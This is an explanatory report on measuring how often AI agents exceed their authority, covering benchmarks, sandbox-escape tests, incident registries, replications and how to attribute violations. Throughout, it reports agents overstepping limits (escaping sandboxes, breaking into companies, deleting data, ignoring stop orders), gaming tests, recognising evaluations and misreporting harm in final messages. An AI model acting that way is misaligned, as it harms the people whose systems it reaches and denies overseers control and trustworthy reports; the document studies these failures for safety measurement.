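Zhang, Li and colleagues took this approach in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 simulated tasks, by starting with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum. No access control prevents the agent from posting there from the user's account, but doing so exceeds its authority and isn't necessary to finish the task.

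The researchers tested four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3 (from the Chinese company Z.ai), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran each model at both low and high reasoning effort in each of three harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and keeps it working. Each of the 24 combinations attempted each task once, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Claude Opus 5.5 read the record of each run, along with evidence such as changed files, and judged whether the agent had taken one of the actions listed as out of bounds for that task. A human who labelled 100 of the runs without seeing these verdicts agreed with 97. In one disagreement, the human thought the AI agent went too far when a user asked it to send performance dates to a booking agent and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier.

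Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. A model doesn't have a single attempt rate, because the rate also depends on the harness. Across both effort levels, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 13.5% in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would do direct harm. The violation rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the whole benchmark, 36.6% of the violations came from tasks without direct harm, and a count based on consequences would omit them.

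In AuthorizationBench, more reasoning made almost no difference overall, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. By contrast, Bouke reads a chart of the message-board episode at OpenAI as showing that participation rose from about zero at the lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest. The results may differ because every task in AuthorizationBench has a permitted solution, which an agent can find by thinking for longer, while an agent that thinks for longer about an impossible task may only find more ways around the rules.

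Agents that consulted the user before finishing violated a boundary in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The association held after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. More cautious agents may both ask more and violate fewer boundaries, so this doesn't prove that asking prevents violations. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always answered and never changed its mind.

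In Bouke's terms, 19.2% is a probability per run, not a rate per step, and each run had a budget of 35 turns and five minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort reached the turn limit in 22% of its runs. Any of those runs without a violation counted as within bounds, although the agent might have committed one with more turns.

### Siren and the Claude 5.5 models

Anthropic has a test, Siren, that is closer to the summer's break-ins. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how the company gives agents routine work in deliberately weak sandboxes and places something useful outside. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives further details. Siren has 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may add urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but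 they never authorise it to leave the sandbox.

The Claude 5.5 models, including Opus 5.5, and Mythos 5.2 reached outside or tried to in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found there without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, considers these results more reassuring than the headline suggests. That is fair if only misuse of the bait counts as a violation. If any action directed outside the sandbox counts, as Bouke defines it, the relevant figure is 21% to 32%, and the same models look about 20 times worse.

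The test conditions matter just as much. Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards that it builds into its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as a coding and computer-use agent, also without these safeguards. A figure such as 1.6% therefore applies to an unprotected model facing bait that it can reach through a hole in its sandbox. An ordinary customer has more protection and may have a better sandbox.

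Siren also shows that an attempt rate can depend heavily on the agents' instructions. When Anthropic told the agents what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and that they should stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside fell by 68% to 96%, even though the sandboxes were as weak as before. A rate would therefore need to be published with the instructions the agents were given, since a developer could cut its rate by two thirds or more by adding a few sentences that its customers might never include in their own prompts.

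### Whether test rates apply to ordinary work

One objection to all these figures is that testers choose the tasks. AuthorizationBench is based on known failures, and Siren places a temptation next to a gap the agent can exploit. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) notes that the 19.2% figure describes situations known to tempt agents and is "not a census". A developer that chose easier tasks could publish a lower rate without improving its agent.

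A test can also understate the rate, because it may leave out whatever causes trouble in practice. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, so an attempt rate measured there would have been zero. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost when the software compressed the agent's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her orders to stop.

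Another problem is that an agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

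It is hard to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separately examine whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so. An agent could have the ability without ever mentioning it. Simple measures can also conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that the model voiced suspicion of tests more often than other recent Claude models, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

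An agent's suspicion that it is being tested could make the measured rate too low or too high. Some agents may behave better when they think someone is watching. But Mythos 5 committed some of its worst violations after concluding that nothing around it was real. A test full of obvious fakes could make such a model look more dangerous than it is in an office, where its emails clearly go to real people.

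Developers can make their tests broader and more realistic. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, "though it still has limits". Impossible tasks are a particularly good addition because they often appear in Bouke's incidents.

Another reply is that a comparison can be sound even when the absolute rates are not. If two models face the same tasks, harness, instructions and budget, a biased choice of tasks affects both. This argument is strong for AuthorizationBench's paired tasks, where the same agent faces two versions of one situation. It is weaker for models from different developers, because one may be better at recognizing when it is being tested, and some tasks may suit one model's training.

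Rates from real work avoid the artificial setting. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, it detected occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, at a rate below 0.01%. But most ordinary work gives agents little reason to cross a boundary, and monitors miss some violations. So a tiny rate in real work and a rate of 19.2% in AuthorizationBench could both be correct for the same agent.

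Converting a violation rate per opportunity into a rate per task requires knowing how often ordinary work gives an agent the chance to take a forbidden shortcut. If one task in 1,000 resembled those in AuthorizationBench, and agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them, users could expect a violation of this kind about once in 5,200 tasks. If one task in 20 did, they could expect one about every 104 tasks. Nobody has published this frequency, but a developer could estimate it without detecting any violations, by drawing 100,000 ordinary transcripts at random and counting those in which the agent could have taken a forbidden shortcut. If the frequency were one in 1,000, the sample would contain about 100 such cases, enough to estimate it to within about 20%.

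## The view that incidents should be studied case by case and not compared as totals

A developer can sample its own transcripts, but outsiders rarely see any. Most of what they know comes from incidents that somebody chose to make public, through a company's disclosure, a security researcher's demonstration or a user's complaint. News outlets may well cover an agent that deletes a company's database but almost certainly won't cover one that stops at a permission error.

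People who favour studying cases individually conclude that public reports can show how agents fail but not how often. They accept a failure rate from a tester who runs an agent 1,000 times, but they object to totals of events that became public by chance. They therefore reject ranking developers by their reported incidents and doubt forecasts made from incident databases.

### How the Agent Incident Registry treats a case

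Kumar and colleagues built their registry on this principle. They found 602 candidates in 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. Each record has a source the curators could open and a quoted sentence that establishes the event. They set aside another 52 leads that had no such source.

Their rules combine all reports of one event into one record, and a criminal campaign gets one record however many malicious files or victims it involves. A software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. The AI Incident Database similarly combines 12 reports of the break-in at Hugging Face into one entry, *Incident 1604*, and its editors added later discoveries to the same entry. Extra news coverage therefore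 doesn't raise the count, but an attack on one person counts the same as an attack on thousands.

The registry also separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. Replit's agent destroyed real data, so that record counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Nobody documented any harm to a customer, so this record counts as demonstrated capability, although the researchers' paper called it a "real-world exploit".

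Finally, each record has one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 380 | 124 (33%) |
| The AI system was the target | 69 | 29 (42%) |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 | 31 (86%) |
| Someone only drew a response out of the system | 2 | 0 |

People who follow bad advice and come to no harm have little to report, so the third row does not show that acting on an AI system's output usually ends badly.

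### How an event comes to light

The same problem affects the whole registry. Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each event became public, and this nearly determines whether a record involves harm:

| Route to the public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a researcher or vendor disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
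| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, that share would fall to 27% even though agents would be no safer.

Kumar and colleagues' main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, so it excludes self-driving cars, for example. Of these records, 81 (24%) involve realised harm. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 records, none with realised harm. The share rises to 31% without that site and to 40% without the ten largest sources, which supplied half of the records but only 14 of the 81 that involve realised harm. Both 24% and 40% depend on who was publishing, so neither is the true figure.

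Autonomy may well be dangerous, but the registry can't be used to show it, for the same reason. The share of records with realised harm is 8% for assistants that act at a user's request and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants came from disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about autonomous systems. Among the remaining records, the shares are about the same, at 6 out of 7 for assistants and 30 out of 33 for autonomous systems.

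The labels call for some caution. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so nobody knows how often two independent readers would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Sceptical readers can at least check individual records against the quoted sources.

The registry can show what a safety test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test made up of 1,054 prompt injection cases. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database with no attacker involved, as Replit's did. The registry doesn't have to be a representative sample to show this, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

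### What aviation learned from reports it could not count

Aviation has studied incidents case by case for 50 years. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines' pilots.

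The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA, which runs the system because it has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers limited immunity from enforcement to people who report within ten days. NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports.

NASA won't use incident reports to estimate how often anything happens, even when it has thousands of them. In a caveat attached to *Altitude Deviations* (2008), a set of 50 reports about aircraft at the wrong height, NASA says it receives several thousand such reports a year. These could be more than half of all altitude deviations or a small fraction, so the total is only a minimum. Near-collisions might also seem more common in one area than another only because pilots there are keener to report them.

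Twenty-one of the 50 reports concern departures from one airport, Teterboro in New Jersey, though this doesn't mean Teterboro had 42% of the country's altitude deviations. The summaries repeatedly describe pilots making the same mistake. The departure procedure required them to level off at 1,500 feet before climbing to 2,000, and they climbed too soon. Someone redesigning the procedure or training pilots to fly it would learn a lot from these reports without knowing the rate of deviations.

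NASA credits the system with a role in several lasting changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and question each other's decisions, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Analysts have also sent more than 8,150 alerts about specific hazards to organisations that could act on them. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents this work prevented, so the evidence that the method succeeds consists of individual cases.

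### Rebuilding incidents as tests

Researchers can come close to repeating an AI agent incident to see whether the same thing happens, whereas a flight described in a pilot's report can't be repeated. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a system that turns public reports into repeatable experiments.

AI agents searched the web and found 253 reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. They compared each report with the most detailed source available, which confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after corrections, left seven unconfirmed, and contradicted two. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error.

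Of the 244 verified incidents, 199 were suitable for rebuilding, mainly because an action that the agent chose had caused the harm. Wang and colleagues assigned each a root cause:

| Root cause | All 199 incidents |
|---|---|
| Obeying instructions from an untrusted source, as in prompt injection | 82 |
| Taking a high-impact step that should have needed approval | 27 |
| Pursuing a goal beyond the agent's scope | 27 |
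| Acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database | 25 |
| Using a malicious or altered tool | 21 |
| Other causes, such as ignoring an explicit rule | 17 |

How incidents become public also affects the totals. Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. The full list combines these groups, which makes prompt injection look like the main danger. In 62 of the 72 harmful incidents there was no attacker, and the most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21). Successful attackers have reason to keep quiet, so two may be an undercount. Still, a company that spent its whole safety budget on prompt injection would be preparing for attacks that are common in research demonstrations but rare among the recorded cases of harm.

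To rebuild an incident, ROGUE-AI treats the report as a claim that a particular hazard caused the harm. It creates two offline versions of the situation that differ only in that hazard. For the Replit incident, a user asks an agent to repair the search function of a demo application during a freeze on changes. In one version, the project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes 1,206 records. In the control version, the same tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard is

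*τ* = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

and the report's explanation holds for a given model if *τ* is above zero.

Several checks guard against a rigged test. A reckless script must be able to cause the harm in the first version but never in the control. A model from a different vendor reviews each rebuild for hints or pressure that were not in the original report. Ordinary code then inspects the files or accounts to determine whether harm occurred. Asking the agent would be unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

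Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them. In 32 replications, harm was significantly more common with the hazard than without it. Another 23 showed some harm but too little to be sure of a difference, two showed harm but had no control for comparison, and 51 showed none.

ROGUE-AI's headline figure is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of replications. The original runs, on five current models, reproduced it in 57 of 108 (53%). The higher figure also counts 39 of the 51 initial failures, which ROGUE-AI later reproduced by using older or weaker models, allowing more steps or adding product details. Of the 32 clear results, five used a control that differed from the incident in more than the hazard, and two used a malicious mail server that copied every message, so any email the agent sent counted as harm. That leaves at least 25 cases with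 strong evidence and neither flaw.

Twenty-five well-tested explanations are still useful because they suggest remedies. For the incidents that the models repeated most often, Wang and colleagues followed each tool's output with a note that named the hazard and its consequence, such as a warning that the tests would delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in one of 40 sessions. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the five models' harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%.

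### From a case back to a rate

Rebuilding an incident also provides a denominator, the number of sessions run, which the original report lacks. The five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

Researchers can estimate a rate from a single case by recreating it and running it many times. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks began using a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, half of them without a key they needed to finish. When a configuration file listed the board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted. This rate covers only the decision to start coordinating, because the break-in depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure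 that an offline test couldn't copy.

These rates still depend on the choice of cases. Differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explain 2%. Wang and colleagues chose one or two incidents from most types, regardless of whether the catalogue held one example or 27. A different selection could easily have moved the 18% to 33% range up or down. Like AuthorizationBench's figures, these rates can't predict harm in ordinary work without an estimate of how often agents meet each hazard.

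### Whether anyone can tell if a developer is improving

A critic can reply that society still needs totals. If a developer's agents caused 20 known incidents last year and 30 this year, a regulator will want to know whether things are getting worse, and may not be able to tell from case studies, however good they are.

In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did too little to analyse or act on them (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Between January 2018 and February 2025, aeroplanes and helicopters on two local routes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times, according to the board's chairwoman (Homendy, *On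 The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, 2026). The encounters clustered in several places, including the site of the crash.

An earlier analysis by the board used different criteria and included the total number of flights. According to GPB, an American public broadcaster, the analysis found 15,214 close encounters during 944,179 commercial flights to and from the airport, or about one in every 62. The FAA also had warnings from local controllers about the helicopter routes, but one controller's concern is easier to dismiss than a rate of one in 62.

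Kumar and colleagues accept that their registry can't show whether a developer is improving. They rule out using it to rank vendors, which would penalise openness just as ranking chemical plants by reported near misses would. Sources also seldom mention the safeguards that worked. They propose using the cases to design better tests and relying on those tests for measurement.

ROGUE-AI shows how this could work. Wang and colleagues later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same 63. It also avoided the harm in five cases where at least four of the earlier models had repeated it. This evidence of improvement doesn't depend on how many incidents the press reported. The evidence is incomplete because Anthropic's safety filter blocked another 30 replications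 and a setup error excluded 15. And since the replications are public, a developer could train a model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere.

The critic is right that tests can't replace measurement of real use. But the Washington figures came from recorded flight paths, not from pilots' voluntary reports. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that voluntary reports can't produce statistically valid measures of safety, while flight recorders can cover every flight by a properly equipped aircraft. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that NASA designed a separate survey of pilots to track safety incidents, but reviewers concluded that nobody should use its data to measure rates or trends.

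Flight recorders don't record what a pilot was trying to do, so airlines still need the pilots' accounts. The closest equivalent for AI agents is the developer's log of every run. A regulator who wanted to know whether 30 incidents in one year were worse than 20 in another would have to ask for those logs to be searched with the same definitions and effort for both years.

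## Whether a violation belongs to the model, the developer or the environment

A regulator who obtained every developer's logs would still have to decide whose total should include each violation. Up to four parties may be involved in one violation: the developer of the model, the company running the agent, an outside evaluator that built the test, and the owner of the system the agent reached. For the incidents of 2026, this decision can change which developer ranks worst.

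### One evaluator and four developers

Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm, provided the test environments in Anthropic's four incidents and those from which an OpenAI model and a Meta model broke into outside systems. Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini got into three companies.

Irregular considers all of these a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that the firm fixed the problem the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of it, because Anthropic's earliest incident dates from January.

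On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about the first three incidents it had found. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the incident involving OpenAI's model. Constantin reports that all four developers knew by the end of July, but they disclosed separately, with Google last, seven weeks after Anthropic. A ranking drawn up at the end of August would have shown no incidents for Google. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

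The developers also described the same fault differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Anthropic wrote of a "misunderstanding" with its partner and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. In a letter about Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's own sandboxing, monitoring and process for approving tests with reduced safeguards. Robinson (2026), in an overview for lawyers, points out that the contracts are not public, so outsiders don't know who had agreed to check what.

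### Three ways to assign the same incidents

Eleven incidents illustrate how much the choice matters: nine from Irregular's tests, the break-in at Hugging Face, and AISI's cyber test. The count of nine follows Anthropic's practice of grouping runs by victim. The Hugging Face break-in counts as one incident, although the agents also used accounts on other services.

Analysts could attribute each incident to the model's developer, to the party that controlled the technical boundary, or to every party that contributed a cause. The table treats the model's conduct as a contributing cause in all 11 incidents and leaves out the owners of the systems the agents reached.

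| Party | By model's developer | By control of the boundary | By contributing cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irregular | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| AISI | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 22 |

Anthropic has the most incidents of any developer if each incident is attributed to the model's developer, but none if it is attributed to whoever controlled the boundary. OpenAI still has one incident under the second method because it built and ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The counts by model developer add up to 12 because AISI's test is counted twice, once for each of the two developers whose models committed violations in it.

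Grouping by root cause would change the order again. If Irregular's nine incidents count as one fault, each of the four developers gets one incident for it. OpenAI then has the most, with three, followed by Anthropic with two, and Google and Meta with one each.

The best argument for counting violations by developer is that customers use the same model in many environments. Irregular can close one connection, but the model will also run in other companies' networks, which have other gaps. The drawback of this method is that a developer could lower its total by allowing fewer outside tests.

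Assigning each violation to the party that controlled the boundary directs attention to whoever could have closed the gap. But this method counts no violations against Anthropic for conduct that Anthropic itself calls misaligned. It also assumes that each boundary has one owner, whereas in Anthropic's incidents the technical barrier belonged to Irregular and the instructions came from Anthropic.

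Counting every contributing cause describes a single incident best, but the results are the hardest to add up because 11 incidents become 22 entries. Splitting each incident equally among its parties would bring the total back to 11, with about 2.3 incidents for Anthropic and 1.8 for OpenAI, but nothing in the evidence supports equal shares. It is also unclear which causes to count. Some of the companies Claude broke into had weak passwords, and OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, another company's software for distributing code packages. Few people would want to list a company that was broken into among those responsible.

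Assigning each incident to its main cause could avoid double counting, but opinions about the main cause can change. When Anthropic changed its view in September from operational failure to misalignment, three incidents would have moved from Irregular's total to Anthropic's, even though no agent had done anything new.

### How much comes from the model

One way to estimate the model's part in a violation is to put different models in the same environment, as AISI did in its test. AISI acknowledges that it contributed to the violations itself. Besides the open connection and the missing instructions about how to use it, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within bounds. Anthropic and OpenAI also contributed by letting AISI switch off their safety filters.

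But five of the seven models had no recorded violations in their 44 runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have had one, so the open connection can't fully explain the violations. The faulty prompt can't either, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds despite having the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Some of the other models may have lacked the skill to commit a violation, so their lack of recorded violations doesn't prove restraint.

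Another way is to keep the same model and change its situation. In an earlier study, from April, AISI gives the example of an AI system that deletes messages suggesting restrictions on it. The system may have misunderstood ambiguous instructions, but if it deletes more of these messages when its goals conflict with its operators' goals, misalignment is the more likely explanation. In the study, stronger incentives of this kind increased unsanctioned behaviour on average, but clarifying or modifying the instructions had a comparable effect. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may therefore affect the count of violations about as much as some of the pressures that reveal misalignment.

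Credit for improvement is just as hard to assign. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware of being tested. Only better training would be a reason to expect fewer violations in ordinary work.

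The Hugging Face incident clearly counts against OpenAI, which trained the model, ran the test and controlled the network. The remaining question is which parts of the company's work to fix. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training reinforced it. Communication among staff also failed. One team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in July didn't know the board existed. A count by developer would record one incident for OpenAI whether the fault lay in training, security or both.

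### Recording causes before assigning blame

Investigators can describe what caused an incident without first choosing a culprit. Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where an investigator may trace a crash back from a pilot's mistake to poor supervision and company policy. They add two kinds of cause to the cognitive errors that an agent makes during a run:

- **System factors** are present before the run starts. They include the training data, the training method, the standing instructions known as a system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
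- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation. They include the task, the tools available and the information that the agent encounters.

System factors make a failure more likely, contextual factors set it off, and a cognitive error is the last link in the chain. Mythos 5's malicious package had causes of every kind:

| Kind of cause | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
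| System | Mythos 5 was prone to biased reasoning, for which Anthropic found no single root cause in training | Anthropic |
| Contextual (tools) | The test machine had an open internet connection | Irregular, or Anthropic by checking |
| Contextual (task) | The prompt denied that there was internet access and set no limits on the search | Anthropic |
| Contextual (information) | A setup document in the fictional scenario named a software package that did not exist | Irregular, which built the test |
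| Cognitive | The model took the year 2026 and unfamiliar security certificates as proof of a simulation | Anthropic, through training |

The table is more useful for preventing a recurrence than for ranking, which Ezell and colleagues didn't design their scheme to do. It doesn't produce a number to rank by, but each row suggests a different repair. Closing the connection would have prevented this incident, but the model would still have had its habit of explaining away evidence, which a later user could have encountered.

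Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the exact version of the model and system, settings such as random seeds, a redacted activity log, and a description of each tool and what it could access. Developers and companies running agents would keep more detailed records for investigators, including the inputs and outputs of every component, a log of changes between versions, and each tool's state before and after the agent used it. They would also record how the agent got access to each tool. This matters for attribution because it shows whether the agent used an account its operator supplied or opened its own, as Mythos 5 did to publish its package.

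The logs also have to still exist when a violation is discovered. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to uncover a slow attack. Anthropic's January incident came to light in August, by which time a company that kept transcripts for only six months might already have deleted the evidence.

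Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when an attacker compromises an agent. They suggest that the same description could help with incidents that had no attacker, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's. For several items, a report would give both the design and what actually happened, including the tools available and used, the autonomy allowed and exercised, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents.

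These pairs separate the year's main cases well. Irregular's tests were designed to have no internet access, but the agents used the internet anyway. AISI's design included internet access, so the violation was what the agents did with it. OpenAI's design called for agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board. An investigator could see these differences without judging what any model believed.

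A report would also record the delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents that passed on a task. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's system, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A log of only the hesitant agent's commands would leave out the pressure from the other agent.

The full list includes every message, every step of written reasoning and the access tokens the agents used, which few companies would want to hand over. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a competitor to disclose secrets, and they leave open which items should be mandatory. A public count could use only the model and its version, who started the run, who set each boundary, and the planned and actual access.

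### Making the operator report

In the chemical industry, the company operating a process must report a release from it, even if a contractor opened the wrong valve, so no investigation is needed to decide who reports. A company therefore can't improve its record by hiring outsiders for its most dangerous jobs. The company's incident rate also includes contractors' working hours in its denominator, so it accounts for both their mistakes and their exposure.

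The equivalent for agents would be for the operator to report the violation. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act instead places the duty to report serious incidents on the providers of high-risk systems, and that only harm triggers this duty. It would therefore usually not cover a violation that a maintainer or a firewall stopped in time.

An operator rule suits a company that uses an agent in its own business. The company chose the task and the permissions, so it knows better than the developer what it authorised. If an agent sorting invoices opens the payroll folder, the developer may not know that the folder was off limits.

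Irregular's tests are a harder case because the developers differ on who was operating the agents. Anthropic says it regularly runs such evaluations in environments built by its partner, while OpenAI writes that Irregular "was running" the evaluation of its model. If both accounts are taken literally, Anthropic would report its own four incidents and Irregular would report OpenAI's one, although the same fault caused all five.

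The chemical rule suggests treating the evaluator as a contractor, so the client would report any incident. Anthropic would then report four incidents, Google three, OpenAI two and Meta one. AISI would report its own test, because it chose the task and ran the agents for its own purposes. This seems the best simple rule for a public total because each incident has one reporter, whom the parties can agree on before the run begins.

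A serious weakness of the rule is that it splits up each model's record. Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test would no longer appear beside its conduct in Anthropic's. If 1,000 companies each reported one violation by the same model, no company's total would look alarming. Every report should therefore name the model, so that readers can also sort incidents by developer. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, on the model reportedly involved in Meta's incident, allows this sorting by treating developer and deployer as separate roles.

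Operators may also lack the evidence to report properly. When a business uses a developer's model over the internet, the developer may hold logs that the business can't see. Ezell and colleagues note that some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores no data, and in those cases the business would need to keep its own record.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the operator rule almost unavoidable. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using AISI's benchmark software. Robinson says the firm had blocked most of the web but left GitHub reachable for package maintenance. The agent downloaded the benchmark's files from GitHub and read the answers. Robinson classes this as a failure of the benchmark's integrity rather than an escape, and it is not among the 11 incidents.

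Frontier Security's chief executive said the model lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. That may be true, but Frontier Security had also left the answers where the model could get them. If events are attributed to the model's developer, this one counts against Moonshot, even though another firm set up the test and held the logs. Under the operator rule, Frontier Security would report it and name the model.

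Operators can also retrain an open-weight model or remove its safeguards, and its behaviour then depends less on the original developer. A report should say whether the operator had changed the model. Many violations would still go unreported, because criminals won't file reports and hobbyists may not know they should. Moonshot can't search the logs on strangers' computers the way Anthropic searched its own transcripts. A ranking should therefore list an open-weight model with no reports as "unknown", because a zero would make it look safer than a model whose developer had searched for violations and published them.

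## Whether totals from different developers can be compared

A developer that searches its logs will still miss some violations, and it may not publish all the ones it finds. A published count is therefore roughly

*R* = *N* × *d* × *p*

where *N* is the number of violations that really occurred, *d* is the detection probability (the chance that the search or monitoring in use finds a given violation), and *p* is the probability that the developer discloses a violation it has found.

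Suppose Developer A's agents commit 50 violations in a year. A finds 80% of them and publishes every one it finds, so it reports 40. Developer B's agents commit 200. B finds 20% of them and publishes half of those, so it reports 20. B's agents committed four times as many violations, but B's reported total is half as large. If A improves its search until it misses nothing, its reported total rises to 50 and A looks even worse compared with B.

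Dividing by the number of runs doesn't solve this, because a weak search lowers the rate by the same proportion as the total. The formula is also a simplification. A developer is probably more likely to find a break-in than a misleading sentence in a progress report, and more likely to disclose an event that a journalist already knows about.

### How Anthropic's search grew

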